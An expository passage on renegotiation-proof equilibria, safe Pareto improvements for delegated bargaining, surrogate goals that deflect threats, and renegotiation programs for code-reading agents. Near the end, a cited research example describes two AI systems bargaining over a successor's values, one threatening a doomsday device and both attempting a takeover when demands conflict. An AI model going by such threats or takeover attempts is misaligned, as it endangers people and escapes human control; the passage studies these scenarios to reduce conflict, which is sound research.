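Penance works at the same discount factors as permanent defection, so the prospect of renegotiation doesn't make cooperation harder for Ana and Ben to sustain. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) with showing that this holds for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in general, but they note that it is unusual. In other games it may be hard to punish one player without hurting the other. The punishment must keep the offender below their normal payoff, even if the offender responds as well as possible,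 while giving the victim at least their normal payoff.

Farrell and Maskin claimed that if the players are patient enough, having a punishment of this kind for each player is sufficient to pass the weak test. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stronger conditions. The penance plan does not depend on the theorem, because we can check each step of the plan directly.

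This requirement limits how unequal an agreement can be. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms restrict their output to share a monopoly profit. If renegotiation were impossible, patient firms could sustain any division that gave both something. Under the weak test, each firm must get more than a ninth of the profit, or almost a third if they compete on price. A firm can't take nearly everything because it would need a punishment that left its rival with even less while preserving its own large share, and none exists.

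In some games, renegotiation rules out cooperation. Suppose Ana and Ben play stone-scissors-paper, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. If they choose at random, each expects 1/3, but they could get 1/2 each by taking turns to win. To enforce the turn-taking, Ben would need a way to keep Ana's payoff low while doing well himself. But whatever he does, her best reply earns her at least as much as he gets, so only the outcome of 1/3 each passes the weak test. Such games are exceptions, since patient players in almost any two-player game have at least one efficient equilibrium that passes.

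### Which alternatives the players may propose

The parties to a contract can write an expected revision into it at the start, but in a repeated game it is less clear which revisions players should expect. Under the weak test, players may propose switching only to what their current plan already prescribes at another point. A plan of always defecting passes this test because it prescribes the same future at every point, so players have no alternative to propose. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* gives this as a reason to prefer a stronger test.

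An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and no other equilibrium that passes would be better for both players at any point. When *δ* is at least one half, Ana and Ben can reject permanent defection and propose the penance plan instead. The penance plan passes the strong test because everything it prescribes, including the penance, is efficient.

However, some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, including the price-setting game when the firms are patient. Farrell and Maskin also concede that the test may be too demanding, because it can rule out a plan in favour of an alternative that the players would later abandon.

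Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently developed the same weak test in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. In their stronger test, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, players may propose any plan that passes the weak test, but somebody can object that the new plan is itself open to a better proposal. If a chain of such proposals leads back to the original plan, the original survives. At least one set of equilibria always meets this standard. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for some payoffs and intermediate discount factors, only plans in which behaviour cycles survive. Farrell and Maskin doubt that the objection would always persuade people, especially if the new plan could be defended in the same way.

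Pearce's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* takes a different approach, which Farrell and Maskin also summarise. Players may abandon a punishment only for a plan that would be better for both even at its worst point, counting its own punishments. It is not enough that both would rather return to cooperation. If Ana and Ben need some punishment to sustain cooperation, it makes sense for them to compare whole plans instead of asking to skip the punishment each time it falls due.

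Permanent defection can fail Pearce's test too. If *δ* is 0.8, two weeks of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, because the offender gains 1 but loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. Each player still averages 1.64 from the start of those two weeks, compared with 1 from defecting forever. Pearce's test rules out needlessly severe punishments, but it can allow ones that hurt both sides. Very patient players lose almost nothing from the restriction.

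### When the talks themselves can fail

Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, model what happens when negotiation breaks down, which none of these definitions describes. In their model, each period starts with talks in which the players negotiate how to play and can pay each other. If the talks fail, no money changes hands and the players follow a default until they next negotiate. The default may be wasteful, as when a union strikes or a firm locks out its workers.

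An earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, shows how to calculate the result. The players always agree in equilibrium, and they split the gain over the default according to fixed bargaining weights. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weights, and their default after any breach is mutual defection. If Ana cheats, they will negotiate a return to cooperation from equal positions, and each will get 2 again. Ana loses nothing by cheating, so this default does not deter her. An effective punishment has to weaken the offender's position in the next talks.

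The default after Ana cheats could instead be that she does penance. She will accept 0 instead of 1 only if complying improves her position in the next talks. With *δ* at 0.8 and the harshest default she would still follow, she averages 1.4 and Ben 2.4, a total of 3.8. Cooperating immediately raises the total to 4, and they split the extra 0.2 equally, so she gets 1.5 and he gets 2.5. She can pay him 2.5 at once, after which both cooperate. Cheating gains her 1 now but costs her a fine worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 today, so she has no reason to cheat. Nobody carries out the penance, but it determines the size of the fine.

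This arrangement requires more patience than simple penance does. The players split the gain from agreement equally, so an offender's average payoff never falls below 1.5. Cheating therefore gives Ana 3(1 − *δ*) + 1.5*δ*, which is no more than 2 only if *δ* ≥ 2/3.

Bargaining power can also determine whether the parties cooperate at all. Suppose Ben can do a job for Ana each week that costs him 2 and is worth 6 to her, for a gain of 4, but no court will enforce their agreement. If Ben can claim half of the gain while they cooperate, he has 2 a week to lose by shirking, and he will work if the discount factor *δ* is at least one half. If he can claim only a quarter, *δ* must be at least two thirds. If Ana has all the bargaining power, he never works, however patient they both are, because she cannot credibly promise him any share of the gain.

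Equilibria that satisfy Miller and Watson's axioms exist at every discount factor, and for a given game they all produce the same total payoff. The theory therefore makes sharper predictions than the other definitions, but it takes the bargaining weights as given and requires that the players can pay each other.

### Proposals that must survive later proposals

For games with a last round, such as many computer protocols, Pass and shelat (2011), in *Renegotiation-Safe Protocols*, let whoever is about to move propose new strategies for everyone for the rest of the game. A proposal counts only if it raises the proposer's expected payoff and will not itself be renegotiated later. The other players need not gain, unlike in Farrell and Maskin's tests. A plan is renegotiation-safe if nobody can make a proposal that counts. In the last round, the renegotiation-safe plans are the Nash equilibria,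 and we can find those for earlier rounds by working backwards.

Some games have no renegotiation-safe plan. Suppose Ana and Ben make simultaneous announcements before choosing slots in the Scheduling Game. Ana can propose meeting in slot 1, which gives her 3. Meeting there is a Nash equilibrium and they can't change the plan later, so her proposal is credible. Ben can make an equally credible proposal to meet in slot 2, which gives him 3. No plan gives both of them 3, so at least one of them can always credibly propose a plan they prefer.

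If the players speak in turn, a safe plan exists. Pass and shelat prove this for all finite games in which everyone sees every move and players move one at a time, except perhaps in the last round. The last speaker gets all the bargaining power. In the Scheduling Game, for example, if Ben speaks last, the safe plan is to meet in slot 2, because he would change the plan back if Ana proposed slot 1.

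Pass and shelat apply the idea to secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into pieces so that, for example, any three of five people can recover it together. Suppose everyone wants to learn the secret but prefers that few others do. If they reveal their pieces in turn, each of the remaining three people can work out the secret once two pieces are public, and would rather not reveal their own. Yet revealing every piece is a Nash equilibrium, because one person withholding a piece wouldn't change who learns the secret if the others still revealed theirs.

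This plan is not renegotiation-safe. Once two pieces are public, the third speaker can propose that nobody reveals any more. Three people then learn the secret instead of five, and neither of the two still to speak would gain by undoing the proposal. More generally, Pass and shelat prove that if a plan is safe, the players could do equally well in a game without the last message. Repeating this step removes every message, so a safe plan gives the players only what they could achieve without communicating.

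Two participants who refuse to renegotiate are enough to solve the problem, even if nobody knows who they are. The protocol reconstructs the secret in several runs side by side, arranged so that every possible pair of participants comes last in one run. With four people, this takes six runs. By the time anyone can recover the secret from one run, every other run is at most two pieces short, and the two who refuse to renegotiate will complete the run in which they come last. If somebody proposes a change before that point, these two stop revealing pieces, and the proposer can only guess the secret. The protocol is very nearly safe, with a small risk that somebody forges a piece.

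The definition covers only changes that a player announces. Pass and shelat therefore also require their protocol to be very nearly a Nash equilibrium, so that no player gains much by cheating in secret.

### How the definitions treat a refusal

In Farrell and Maskin's tests, either player can veto a change, and any available change that benefits both goes through, so the players never bargain over how to share a gain. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, object that features earlier models added to represent bargaining power do not affect which payoffs are possible in equilibrium. The prediction then depends on which equilibrium the analyst picks.

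Even if players can talk freely, they may not agree to a change that benefits both, because a plan can also prescribe how to respond to proposals. Suppose the punishment is still two weeks of mutual defection, with *δ* at 0.8, but anyone who suggests forgiveness and is refused must do penance. If Ana suggests it, Ben gets 2 by accepting and 2.2 by refusing, so he refuses. Ana then gets 1.6, less than the 1.64 she would get by keeping quiet. According to Farrell and Maskin, Asheim (1989) found another obstacle. If either player can insist on returning to the original plan, one of them could agree to forgive, cheat the other, and then restore that plan without being punished.

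Miller and Watson exclude rules like the one against suggesting forgiveness by assuming that what happens after failed talks does not depend on how the talks failed. The assumption is reasonable if each side can blame the other for the breakdown, but less convincing for software agents that keep a reliable record of who proposed what.

The weak test is too lenient for agents who can talk freely, because it accepts permanent defection, which they could easily agree to end. The strong test fits them better when it can be met and neither agent can profit from refusing a good offer. If they can also pay each other and their bargaining power is known, Miller and Watson's approach is more informative. Pass and shelat's definition suits protocols with a fixed order of messages, but whoever sets that order also decides who has the bargaining power.

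Whether players can sustain cooperation can depend on which definition is used. Suppose cooperating alone gives a player −2 instead of 0. Penance still passes both of Farrell and Maskin's tests if *δ* is at least three quarters. But under the condition in Miller and Watson's draft, players with equal bargaining power cannot cooperate at all, however patient they are. Ana would lose 3 by doing penance instead of defecting, and would need to recover that much from Ben in later talks. Her penance gives him only 2 more than mutual defection, so threatening it does not improve his bargaining position.

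## Changing a delegate's instructions so that no party loses

Players in a repeated game can compare a proposed change with what would happen without it, but people who delegate their bargaining often cannot. They hire a lawyer or deploy an AI system because the delegate bargains better than they do, and they may have no idea whether it will insist on its demands or yield. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) ask whether people in this position can still change their delegates' instructions in a way that is certain not to hurt any of them.

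### The Demand Game

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each lets a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Demand, armed | Yield, armed | Demand, unarmed | Yield, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
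| **Yield, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each armed action strictly dominates each unarmed one: it always gives a higher payoff. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, and if both demand the desert, the countries will fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each.

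If the countries could predict what their commissions would do, they might agree on a better outcome. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4 and each country has an expected payoff of 0.75, so both would prefer the outcome worth 1 to each. But there are also equilibria in which one side always wins, and a country that expects to win would refuse that outcome. There is no generally accepted theory for predicting which equilibrium the commissions will reach.

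The countries can avoid this question by changing the instructions. They tell the commissions to choose only between the two unarmed actions and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3 to each side, though it is really worth 1.

| What the commissions would have done | Payoffs | What they do instead | Payoffs they are told | Payoffs to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, armed | −3, −3 | Both demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
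| Only Aliceland demands, both armed | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands, both unarmed | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands, both armed | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands, both unarmed | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield, armed | 1, 1 | Both yield, unarmed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before with the options renamed, so we can expect them to choose the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now make incompatible demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing else changes for the countries. Each country's expected payoff rises by 4 times the probability of war, so neither needs to know that probability to see that it cannot lose. In the symmetric equilibrium, that probability is 1/16, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

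The false payoff of −3 is essential because it keeps the commissions as wary of a clash as they were before. If they knew that an unarmed clash was worth 1, demanding would dominate yielding, both would always demand, and each country would get 1. A country whose commission would otherwise have won the desert would then lose by disarming. In the Scheduling Game, a guaranteed fallback made insisting more attractive in the same way.

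Each country also has to make its new instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise Bobbesia could keep its army and invade. Aliceland can tell its commission to play the new game if Bobbesia's instructions match its own, and to demand the desert with an army if they don't. Bobbesia then can't gain by giving different instructions, since it would get at most 0 and the new game never gives it less than 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that, in program games, some Nash equilibrium carries out the improvement if the default gives each party at least as much as it could secure when the others were trying to hurt it.

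### What makes the change safe

Let *G* be the original game and Π(*G*) the outcome the delegates would reach in it. A changed game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on *G* if, with certainty, every principal likes Π(*G*′) at least as much as Π(*G*). The principals judge both outcomes by their own original payoffs, not by the payoffs they give their delegates. An SPI is strict if at least one principal has a chance of doing better.

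To show that a change is safe, we need to know how play in one game relates to play in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this relation with an outcome correspondence, a rule Φ that assigns to each outcome of *G* a set of outcomes of *G*′, such that Π(*G*′) is certain to be in Φ(Π(*G*)). If the rule assigns an empty set to some outcome, the delegates never reach that outcome in *G*. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that *G*′ is an SPI on *G* exactly when there is an outcome correspondence that assigns to each outcome of *G* only outcomes that are at least as good for everyone.

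A correspondence is a claim about the delegates, so it needs assumptions about how they play. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two:

- **Dominated actions:** Delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and removing one does not affect how they play.
- **Identical structure:** Once no dominated actions remain, delegates play games of identical structure alike. Two games have identical structure, or are isomorphic, if we can turn one into the other by renaming actions and rescaling each player's payoffs. Rescaling means multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

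In the Demand Game, we use the assumption about dominated actions to remove the unarmed actions from the original game. The four remaining outcomes have the same structure as the new game, so we use the assumption about identical structure to pair each with one of the new game's outcomes, as in the table above.

The assumptions are consistent with each other. Imagine that each delegate has a book with one page for each possible game structure, and that each page recommends an action. Given a new game, the delegate removes the dominated actions, finds the page for the structure that remains and takes the recommended action. Two delegates with different books would satisfy both assumptions, although they may still go to war.

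Real delegates may not play identical games the same way. People often use names and context to coordinate, and a commission might demand more readily when it is sending only a leader and not an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any relevant context should be included in the game's description. This preserves the assumption, but fewer pairs of games then count as identical.

The assumption about dominated actions also fails if delegates can make further commitments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two delegates that can each commit to cooperate if the other does might both cooperate, even though defection dominates. The assumption is therefore hard to satisfy with software agents that can read each other's code, and the principals may have to forbid their delegates from making new commitments.

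Even under these assumptions, an SPI may be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, even with two players and even if only one changes its instructions. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. The theorem applies to SPIs that follow from the two assumptions, excludes changes that make no difference, and assumes the game is written out as a full table of payoffs.

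The hard part is matching the actions that survive elimination with other actions in the original game. If there are *m* actions in total and *l* survive, the search takes on the order of *m*ˡ steps. The Demand Game has eight actions, counting both sides, and four survive, so the search takes about 4,096 steps. The search is manageable when few actions survive, but the number of steps grows exponentially with *l*.

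### When only one side changes its instructions

An SPI is unilateral if only one party changes its delegate's instructions. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a robot that works on project 1 or project 2, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example. The robots share a resource that Ben's robot manages. Ana's robot can steal from the resource or refrain, and Ben's can control access tightly or leave it free. Stealing dominates refraining for Ana's robot, so Ben's robot controls access tightly, which makes both robots less productive.

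Ana can instead forbid her robot to steal and tell it to value the results as it would have valued them under the default. Ben's robot then does best by leaving access free.

| Projects chosen | Default: theft and tight control | Replacement: no theft, free access | Payoff Ana's robot is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose 1** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| **Ana 1, Ben 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| **Ana 2, Ben 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
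| **Both choose 2** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |

Ben's payoffs are all exactly 1 higher than before, so his robot's choice between projects has the same structure and the robot needs no new instructions. Ana's true payoffs do not preserve that structure. If her robot used them, project 1 would never be worse for her than project 2, and the robot would have more reason to insist on it. Ben might then get 3 from project 1 instead of the 4 he would have got from project 2 by default. Ana prevents this by giving her robot different payoffs.

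Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that even if only Ana can commit, she has reason to avoid making Ben worse off, because she often cannot count on his robot to give its best response. If it did, she could get 5 by committing to project 1 without theft. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second person will accept almost any offer, but people often split the money equally. Ben may likewise have a temper, a reputation or an earlier commitment that makes him retaliate against a move that leaves him worse off, but he has no such reason to resist an SPI.

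### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes a one-sided change of this kind for an agent that faces extortion, and credits the idea to Oesterheld. A surrogate goal is a new goal given to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. In Baumann's example, the agent comes to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm.

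Suppose Ben demands 2 from Ana's AI system and threatens to do her harm worth 10 if it refuses. The system thinks there is a 10% chance that he would carry out the threat. Ana would lose 1 on average if it refused and 2 if it paid, so it refuses. Ana now instructs it to treat the creation of the sphere as a loss of 10. If Ben threatens to make the sphere instead, and is just as likely to do it, the system still refuses. But if he carries out this threat, Ana loses nothing she cares about. Her expected loss falls from 1 to 0, and Ben is no worse off if making the sphere costs him no more than doing the original harm.

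If the chance were 30%, the system would pay Ben 2 with or without the surrogate goal, because it would lose 3 on average by refusing. A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats that are carried out, but it does not stop extortion from succeeding.

Baumann lists several conditions for a good surrogate goal. It should concern something so rare that it does not distract the agent from its real work, and it should not overlap with the original goal. If Ana fears for her life, "prevent murder" is a bad surrogate because Ben can threaten both goals with a single killing. It also helps if the loss grows with the size of the sphere, because Ben can then make a bigger threat by planning a bigger sphere, without adding a threat against the original goal.

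Ben must also believe that the agent cares about the sphere. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that this conflicts with keeping the surrogate goal from interfering with the agent's other goals. People infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and an agent that never uses resources to prevent spheres seems not to mind them. The agent could waste some resources to prove its sincerity, but an AI system would not need to if others could inspect its goals.

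Finally, threats against the surrogate should be about as attractive to Ben as threats against the original goal. If threats against the surrogate are less profitable, he may punish Ana for adopting it, and the punishment would harm what she really cares about. If they are more profitable, she will face more threats.

### Paying for private information

If both sides knew exactly what each threat would cost Ben, Ana could make the surrogate very slightly more attractive and he would always target it. But he may know things she does not, such as how third parties would react. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this with two payoffs that only Ben knows. He gets θₒ from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θₛ from carrying out one against the surrogate, and he targets the surrogate if θₛ is larger. If a threat would do harm *T* to Ana and he carries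 it out with probability *p*, the surrogate saves her

*p* × *T* × P(θₛ > θₒ).

A surrogate that Ben finds more attractive is more likely to draw his threat, but it also strengthens his bargaining position. Baumann estimates this cost with the Nash solution. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. If the two sides fail to agree, Ana gets −α*T* and Ben gets αθ, where θ is his payoff from carrying out the threat. If she pays him *R* instead, she gains α*T* − *R* and he gains *R* − αθ. The product of these gains is largest when *R* = α(*T* + θ)/2, so each extra unit of θ raises the payment by α/2. The expected cost of the surrogate is therefore

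α × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)] / 2.

For example, suppose *T* = 20, *p* = 0.1 and α = 0.5. As in Baumann's example, θₒ and θₛ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of θₒ is 0 and the mean of θₛ is μ, which Ana can choose when she designs the surrogate.

| μ | Chance that Ben targets the surrogate | Harm avoided | Extra payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
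| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.52 | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.84 | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.97 | 0.75 | 1.21 |

Ana does best with μ at about 2. Above that, she loses more by deflecting each further threat than she would have lost from the threat itself. With less at stake, even a modest surrogate can leave her worse off. If *T* were 2 instead of 20, a surrogate with μ = 0 would avoid harm worth 0.10 but lose her 0.14.

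These figures are only illustrative, because the two formulas are based on different assumptions about the dispute. In the Nash solution the two sides always agree, so Ben never carries out a threat, whereas the estimate of harm avoided assumes that he sometimes does. Baumann is mainly interested in the direction of the effects. A surrogate that is deliberately attractive to Ben is also no longer an SPI, because Ana pays more whenever he would have accepted a payment anyway.

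### Promises that others can check

Bobbesia can see whether Aliceland has raised an army, but it may be unable to see what payoffs Aliceland has given its commission. Some SPIs avoid this problem because they use only promises that others can check by watching what happens.

The simplest such promise is to give up an action, which game theorists call disarmament. Suppose Ana and Ben share a resource as before but have no projects to choose between. By default, she steals and he controls access, which gives her 1 and him 2. If she gives up stealing, his best response is to leave access free, and each gets 4. But disarmament does not work in the Demand Game. If the countries just give up their armies, both commissions will demand the desert, and a country that would have won it ends up with 1 instead of 2.

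The parties can also play a token game. Each secretly writes down a choice, they reveal their choices together, and they then carry out the real outcome they promised in advance for that pair of choices. Without these promises, the choices would not bind anyone. The players keep their true goals, so we can expect them to play the token game as they would play the original only if the real outcomes give it the same structure.

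This requirement rules out a token game for the Demand Game. The outcomes worth (2, 0) and (0, 2) are efficient, so an SPI cannot change their payoffs. The only rescaling that keeps each country's payoffs of 2 and 0 fixed also leaves the payoff from war at −3.

A token game can help if the default outcomes all involve some waste. Suppose each army costs 0.5, which lowers all the armed payoffs by that amount. The countries could write down "demand" or "yield" and attach these outcomes:

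| Choices | Default payoffs | Token game | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3.5, −3.5 | −1, −1 | A lottery: war with probability 4/9, otherwise both yield unarmed |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | A coin toss: Aliceland gets the desert, or both yield unarmed |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | The same coin toss with the roles reversed |
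| **Both yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | Both yield unarmed |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 0.75, so the structure is unchanged and neither country is ever worse off on average. But the countries must still go to war in 4 out of 9 clashes, because they have no false payoffs to make a clash look harmful and so it must actually be harmful.

The most powerful promise depends on what the parties would have done by default. For example, someone who always follows a certain expert's advice could promise to do one thing if the expert recommends demanding and another if the expert recommends yielding. If both countries can prove what their commissions would have chosen, they can replace war with an unarmed clash and leave everything else unchanged. They then need no assumption about games of identical structure, but the commissions might choose differently if they knew about the replacement.

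How hard these SPIs are to find varies a great deal:

| Promise | When an SPI exists | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| **Giving up actions** | The remaining game is safely better with its true payoffs | NP-complete, even if only one of two players disarms |
| **Token game with lotteries** | With two players, never if two or more possible default outcomes have different, efficient payoffs | Efficient methods exist |
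| **Token game without lotteries** | Suitable payoffs exist among the game's definite outcomes | Efficient methods exist for any fixed number of players |
| **Everyone's default is provable** | Some possible default outcome is inefficient | Efficient methods exist |
| **Only one player's default is provable** | The others' responses also leave everyone at least as well off | NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem |

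In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) extend token games by letting players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outside party. They report that these methods substantially outperform earlier ones in experiments.

An outside party could help in the Demand Game with its original payoffs. Suppose the countries value money on the same scale as the desert, and promise that if both write "demand", they will clash without armies and each pay an insurer 4. Each then gets 1 − 4 = −3, as in a war. If the insurer expects this to happen 10% of the time, it can afford to pay each country 0.4 in advance. Every outcome is then 0.4 better for each country than under the default, so the structure is the same, and nobody fights. But the insurer bears a risk, because the countries could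 take the advance and secretly agree never to clash.

Requiring an SPI can also rule out deals that would benefit both principals on average. In a game based on one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the delegates reach an outcome worth (4, 0) half the time and one worth (0, 4) the other half, so each principal expects 2. The principals could instead agree on an outcome worth 3 to each, but this deal is not an SPI, because one of them would have got 4 without it. Principals who are confident of the 50% figure should take the deal. The case for insisting on an SPI is strongest when principals cannot agree on the probabilities.

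### Choosing between several improvements

The Demand Game has only one SPI that makes a difference, but other games have several. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine adding another unarmed action to the game, which lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully if both commissions choose it. The countries could then replace war with either the outcome worth (1, 1) or the annexation, worth perhaps (2, 0). Both outcomes are better for each country than war, which is worth −3, but Aliceland prefers the annexation and Bobbesia prefers the equal outcome. This is the SPI selection problem. If each country makes its instructions conditional on its own favourite, the instructions will not match, and the countries may still go to war.

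The parties may also be unsure which SPI they prefer. One might greatly improve the outcome of a war, while another slightly improves every other outcome. To compare them, a party has to estimate how likely war is, and SPIs were supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever SPI the other asks for, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Bobbesia would still gain 3 in every war that the annexation replaced. If both parties are willing to do this, they need a rule for choosing an SPI, and in a symmetric game a symmetric SPI is a natural choice. But if one party is known to accept anything, the other has every reason to ask for the SPI it likes best. Programs that renegotiate can partly solve this problem by guaranteeing each side a minimum share of the gains.

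## Programs that renegotiate when their demands conflict

Aliceland and Bobbesia must agree on new instructions for their commissions, and each may hold out for the safe improvement it likes best. Software agents that can read each other's code may not need such an agreement, because each player can write a fallback into its own program. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who care only about their own payoffs would include such a fallback, and how much conflict it would prevent.

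### Programs that read each other

In 1984 McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Suppose Ana and Ben play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the same payoffs as before, and each can submit this program or one that ignores its opponent.

| | Ben: always cooperate | Ben: always defect | Ben: copy program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
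| **Ana: always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana: copy program** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben submits the copy program, Ana's best response is to submit it too. They then cooperate without a court or a second meeting. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The copy test is also brittle, since a program that differs by a single space fails it.

Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper's solution lets each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the action it leads to. Each advertisement must then give a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

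The same rule works for lawyers in a divorce. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse's lawyer is also flexible, and is aggressive otherwise. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any alternative, so both can hire one and cooperate.

Kalai and colleagues credit Tennenholtz with a general model of program games in 2004. The equilibria in that model improve on those of the original game but are not fully efficient. Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger result for two-player games with a rich enough set of conditional commitments. Every feasible pair of payoffs can be reached in equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could secure against an opponent trying to hurt them. Players can also choose to make no commitment.

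In the Scheduling Game, each player can guarantee a payoff of 3/7. The equilibria therefore include meeting in slot 1, meeting in slot 2, and tossing a coin to choose between them, as well as inefficient arrangements that give each player only 1/2. The theorem shows that conditional commitments make efficient agreements possible, but it doesn't predict which agreement Ana and Ben will reach.

### Best choices based on wrong beliefs

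DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use a weaker concept called subjective equilibrium. Each player has beliefs about which program the other will submit and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs can be wrong, so the result need not be a Nash equilibrium.

For example, "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", which clashed earlier in the Scheduling Game, form a subjective equilibrium if each player thinks the other is likely enough to have submitted the prudent program. That program yields only to an opponent that always insists.

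Almost any program is a best choice for a player with suitable beliefs, so showing that renegotiation occurs in some subjective equilibrium would mean little. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for programs that players would be willing to use whatever their beliefs, within certain limits.

### How a renegotiation program works

A renegotiation program consists of a default program, which the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function. The function assigns each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for everyone and, for at least one outcome, better for somebody. For example, Ana's function might replace every missed meeting with a meeting in slot 3. Maskin and Moore treated the renegotiation function as a fixed feature of the parties, and it always led to an efficient outcome. Here each player chooses a function, and its results can still be inefficient.

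DiGiovanni and colleagues call the basic version Algorithm 1. Ana's program would run as follows:

1. Check whether Ben's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run Ana's default against it and take the action that the default chooses.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome and compare the results.
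4. If the results are the same, play Ana's part of the replacement.
5. If they differ, play her part of the original outcome.

Suppose Ana's default is "always slot 1", Ben's is "always slot 2", and both functions replace a missed meeting with slot 3. Each program detects that the players would miss each other under the defaults and that both functions give the same replacement, so the players meet in slot 3 and get 1 each. If Ben's function gave slot 2 instead, the replacements would differ and both players would get 0. If he submitted "always slot 2" without a function, Ana's program would go to slot 1 and they would also miss each other.

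The renegotiated outcome can still involve conflict. In an example from DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values, while the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but if the demands conflict, both systems attempt a takeover without using the device.

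If both players add the same renegotiation function to their programs, the change is an SPI (Proposition 1), because the programs depart from the default outcome only to play one that is at least as good for both players. Oesterheld and Conitzer needed assumptions about how delegates treat similar games, but here the programs can calculate what the default programs would have done.

Ana's program has to recognise the structure of Ben's, extract his default and run it. It also has to finish, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all the programs halt against each other. They suggest that the theory might apply to smart contracts on a blockchain, or to climate laws that bind a country only if other countries pass certain laws. They leave the case where players cannot read each other's programs precisely for later work. If future AI systems are as opaque as today's neural networks, they might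 not even be able to recognise the structure of each other's programs.

The second step also requires a verifiable counterfactual, a fact about what Ben's program would have done in a situation that did not arise. Without it, Ben could claim after a clash that he had always intended to demand slot 2, and Ana couldn't tell whether her fallback had made him bolder. DiGiovanni asks whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. A player would give its AI system a surrogate goal and let it do the bargaining, and others would need to check only that the system's goals had changed.

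### Whether a fallback weakens a player's position

Proposition 1 compares outcomes after both players have added a fallback. Ana may still fear that adding hers will cost her bargaining power.

DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming she is certain that, if the two programs fail to renegotiate, Ben's program will respond to hers exactly as it would have responded to her default alone. They also assume that her own default responds the same way to Ben's renegotiation program as to his default. They justify this by arguing that players have no apparent reason to respond differently to a program that doesn't respond differently to them.

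There are then three possibilities:

- **Ben's program has no fallback.** Ana's program runs its default, and Ben's program responds as it would have responded to that default. The outcome is the same as before.
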